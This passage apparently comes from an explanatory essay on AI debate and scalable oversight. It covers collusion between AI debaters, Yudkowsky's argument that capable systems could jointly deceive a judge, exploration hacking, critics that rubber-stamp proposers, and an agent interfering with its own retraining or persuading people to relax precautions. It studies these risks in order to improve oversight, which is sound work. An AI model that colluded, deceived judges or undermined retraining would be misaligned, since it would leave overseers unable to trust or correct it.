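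Bergemann and colleagues prove that the human can prevent this by limiting the monitor to a designed set of rewards. If the monitor misreports the actor's bias, the resulting reward leads the actor to make extreme choices, which the monitor dislikes even more than the choices that would follow an honest report. The human needs to know only the largest bias the monitor might have. The proof assumes that the monitor knows the actor's bias exactly and that people can measure the quality of a choice by its distance from the right number, which they can rarely do in open-ended work.

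#### Deals between opponents

Strictly opposed payoffs remove the incentive to collude within a contest, but shared rewards like those in *The Alignment Waltz* do not. The remaining danger is that the players have goals outside the contest that outweigh winning.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) develops a theory of players that can base their choices on information about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, a program could cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program earn 3 points each instead of 1, and no defector can exploit them. The paper warns that such collusion would undermine safety methods in which AI systems challenge or evaluate one another.

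Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of current approaches to AI safety, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that once AI systems can reason well enough about each other's code, people can no longer play them off against each other, because the group can act as a single agent. On this view, better rules don't solve the problem, since two debaters with a common interest in deceiving the judge would both prefer to keep an agreement with each other than to compete for the payoffs.

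Defenders can reply that training would weaken the agreement, because a debater that spares its opponent loses reward and so learns to do it less. The debaters could preserve the agreement only through exploration hacking, which Buhl and colleagues want to rule out with exploration guarantees.

Current systems seem to behave as the defenders expect. DeepMind's critic became more hostile with training, even though it was playing against the same model. Yudkowsky's argument is about much more capable systems, so this evidence does little to answer it.

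### Cooperation as a replacement for debate

If debaters can't always be kept in opposition, a designer might ask them to cooperate openly. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a procedure modelled on human mediation:

1. Two AI advisers answer a question independently.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that explains the disagreement.
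3. Each adviser keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives an answer.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy for two pairs of advisers.

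| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperation clearly beat debate, but debate was a weak comparison. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge could have scored 50% by tossing a coin. For the first pair of advisers, cooperation did worse than showing the judge two independent arguments. On average, it did slightly worse than accepting the stronger adviser's first answer, although a developer might not know in advance which adviser is stronger.

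The judge's ability mattered too. With the first pair of advisers, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. In its summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?* likewise reports that debate improved on its baselines only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

Cooperation helps weak judges mainly because it leaves them little to do. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in one analysis GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. On roughly a third of the questions, both advisers agreed on the wrong answer. Their stated confidence did little to help identify these errors, because they were usually confident even when they were wrong.

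Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest and didn't train them on the judge's verdicts. Such training could change the results considerably. If both advisers earned reward whenever the judge accepted their agreed answer, and the judge accepted nearly everything, they could earn full reward by agreeing at once on any plausible answer. Cooperation is therefore more promising for getting better answers from models that developers already trust than for supervising models that they don't.

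### Training that may not reach strong play

AlphaZero became superhuman through self-play, and its developers could confirm this by playing it against other programs. Most theory about debate describes what very capable debaters would do once they had learned to play well. Lechner and colleagues object that this theory leaves out how the debaters would learn.

They also question the usual comparison with complexity theory, in which the debaters have much more computing power than the judge. They argue that when an AI seems to solve a problem that should be computationally intractable, it has probably learned something about the cases that arise in the real world. Its advantage over people would then come from what it has learned, and an account of debate would have to explain how debaters learn from the verdicts.

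#### An example in which cooperation learns faster

Suppose one question keeps coming up, and the judge always gives the right verdict on it, whatever the debaters say. Every other question is new, and its answer is no. For each new question, the proposer can choose between two arguments. One is airtight and the other lets the critic win, but the proposer can't tell which is which.

A proposer that receives only new questions will lose half of its debates on average, so no proposer can guarantee a better result. A proposer that gives a random answer every time the repeated question comes up also loses half of its debates. It is therefore optimal by the standard of the best guaranteed result, even though the judge has told it the answer many times. If only the repeated question comes up, half of its answers will be wrong, whereas two debaters cooperating to minimise wrong answers would make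 at most one mistake.

This example shows that a guarantee about winning debates doesn't ensure correct answers. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion Lechner and colleagues draw, that learning can be impossible for opposed debaters where cooperating ones succeed. A proposer that remembered the judge's first verdict would meet the same standard of optimality, and ordinary reinforcement learning would favour it because it wins more often.

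The cooperative alternative also makes a strong assumption, that the debaters already want correct answers. They are supposed to minimise the number of wrong answers, but nobody reveals the correct answers during training, so the developer can't measure how many answers are wrong or reward the debaters for reducing that number.

#### Paying the critic for missed chances

A more practical result from the same paper is that no critic can beat a proposer who has an airtight argument. Every critic therefore has the same worst case, which is to lose every debate. Judged by its worst case, a critic that endorses whatever the proposer says is as good as any other.

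In the paper's example, a question has two possible answers and two possible arguments. The first argument settles the question correctly, while the second leads the judge to accept whatever the critic says. The proposer repeats a winning combination of answer and argument, and tries another after a loss. If it starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and the critic always agrees with it, it keeps winning and never changes its answer. It starts this way one time in four, so on average at least a quarter of answers are wrong.

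The remedy is to count only debates the critic could have won. The critic then does best by always objecting, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right combination.

A developer usually doesn't know which debates a critic could have won. DeepMind partly avoids this problem by comparing several critiques of the same solution, so that training doesn't penalize a critique for losing when all the others lose too.

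#### What a defender has to show

Irving, who led the original debate proposal, accepts that debate can't settle every kind of argument. He lists three requirements: the argument must be stable enough to survive a few errors, it must be compact, and the first debater must know how to answer its claims correctly. Without the third, he points out, someone could rewrite almost any problem in an artificial form that looks stable but that no debater could handle.

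This position is more modest than the claim that debaters can learn to defend any truth. Critics can test it by asking how many important questions have arguments that meet all three requirements. Nobody has measured this for research or other open-ended work.

Irving also acknowledges that experiments since the original proposal have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. A debate can look successful because the questions are too easy for anyone to hide a flaw in an argument. He hopes for more experiments with human participants and for sets of questions designed to expose the problem. In training so far, DeepMind's debaters improved, but Guan and Hou's made no clear progress.

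### Leaving the training rules behind

AlphaZero played its matches under the same rules it had trained on. A model trained through debate, however, may later answer questions without a critic, or carry out long tasks in which each step changes the situation for the next. A rule that kept the model honest in training has no direct effect once the developer removes the opponent and the judge.

In reply, Buhl and colleagues propose keeping the contest running while the system is in use, but the developer then has to protect the contest itself. Unlike a chess program, a capable agent might interfere with the system that retrains it or persuade people to relax the precautions.

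Their claim for debate is also limited. They argue that debate, combined with exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input, would solve outer alignment, which means making the training reward match what the developer wants. A model can still learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward, as the agent that followed an expert bot did.

The model-written games offer some evidence that training carries over best to tasks that resemble the ones trained on. Liu and colleagues also had their 30-billion-parameter model write and solve tasks that involve using software tools over several steps. Its score rose by 13.9 percentage points on a test with a very similar structure, but only by 5.7 and 3.6 points on two others. After training on reasoning games, it gained between 5 and 18 points on most tests of reasoning and science, but only about one point on competition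 mathematics.

These tests measure skill, but persuasive habits can carry over even better, as DeepMind's researchers found when they trained on fewer problems.
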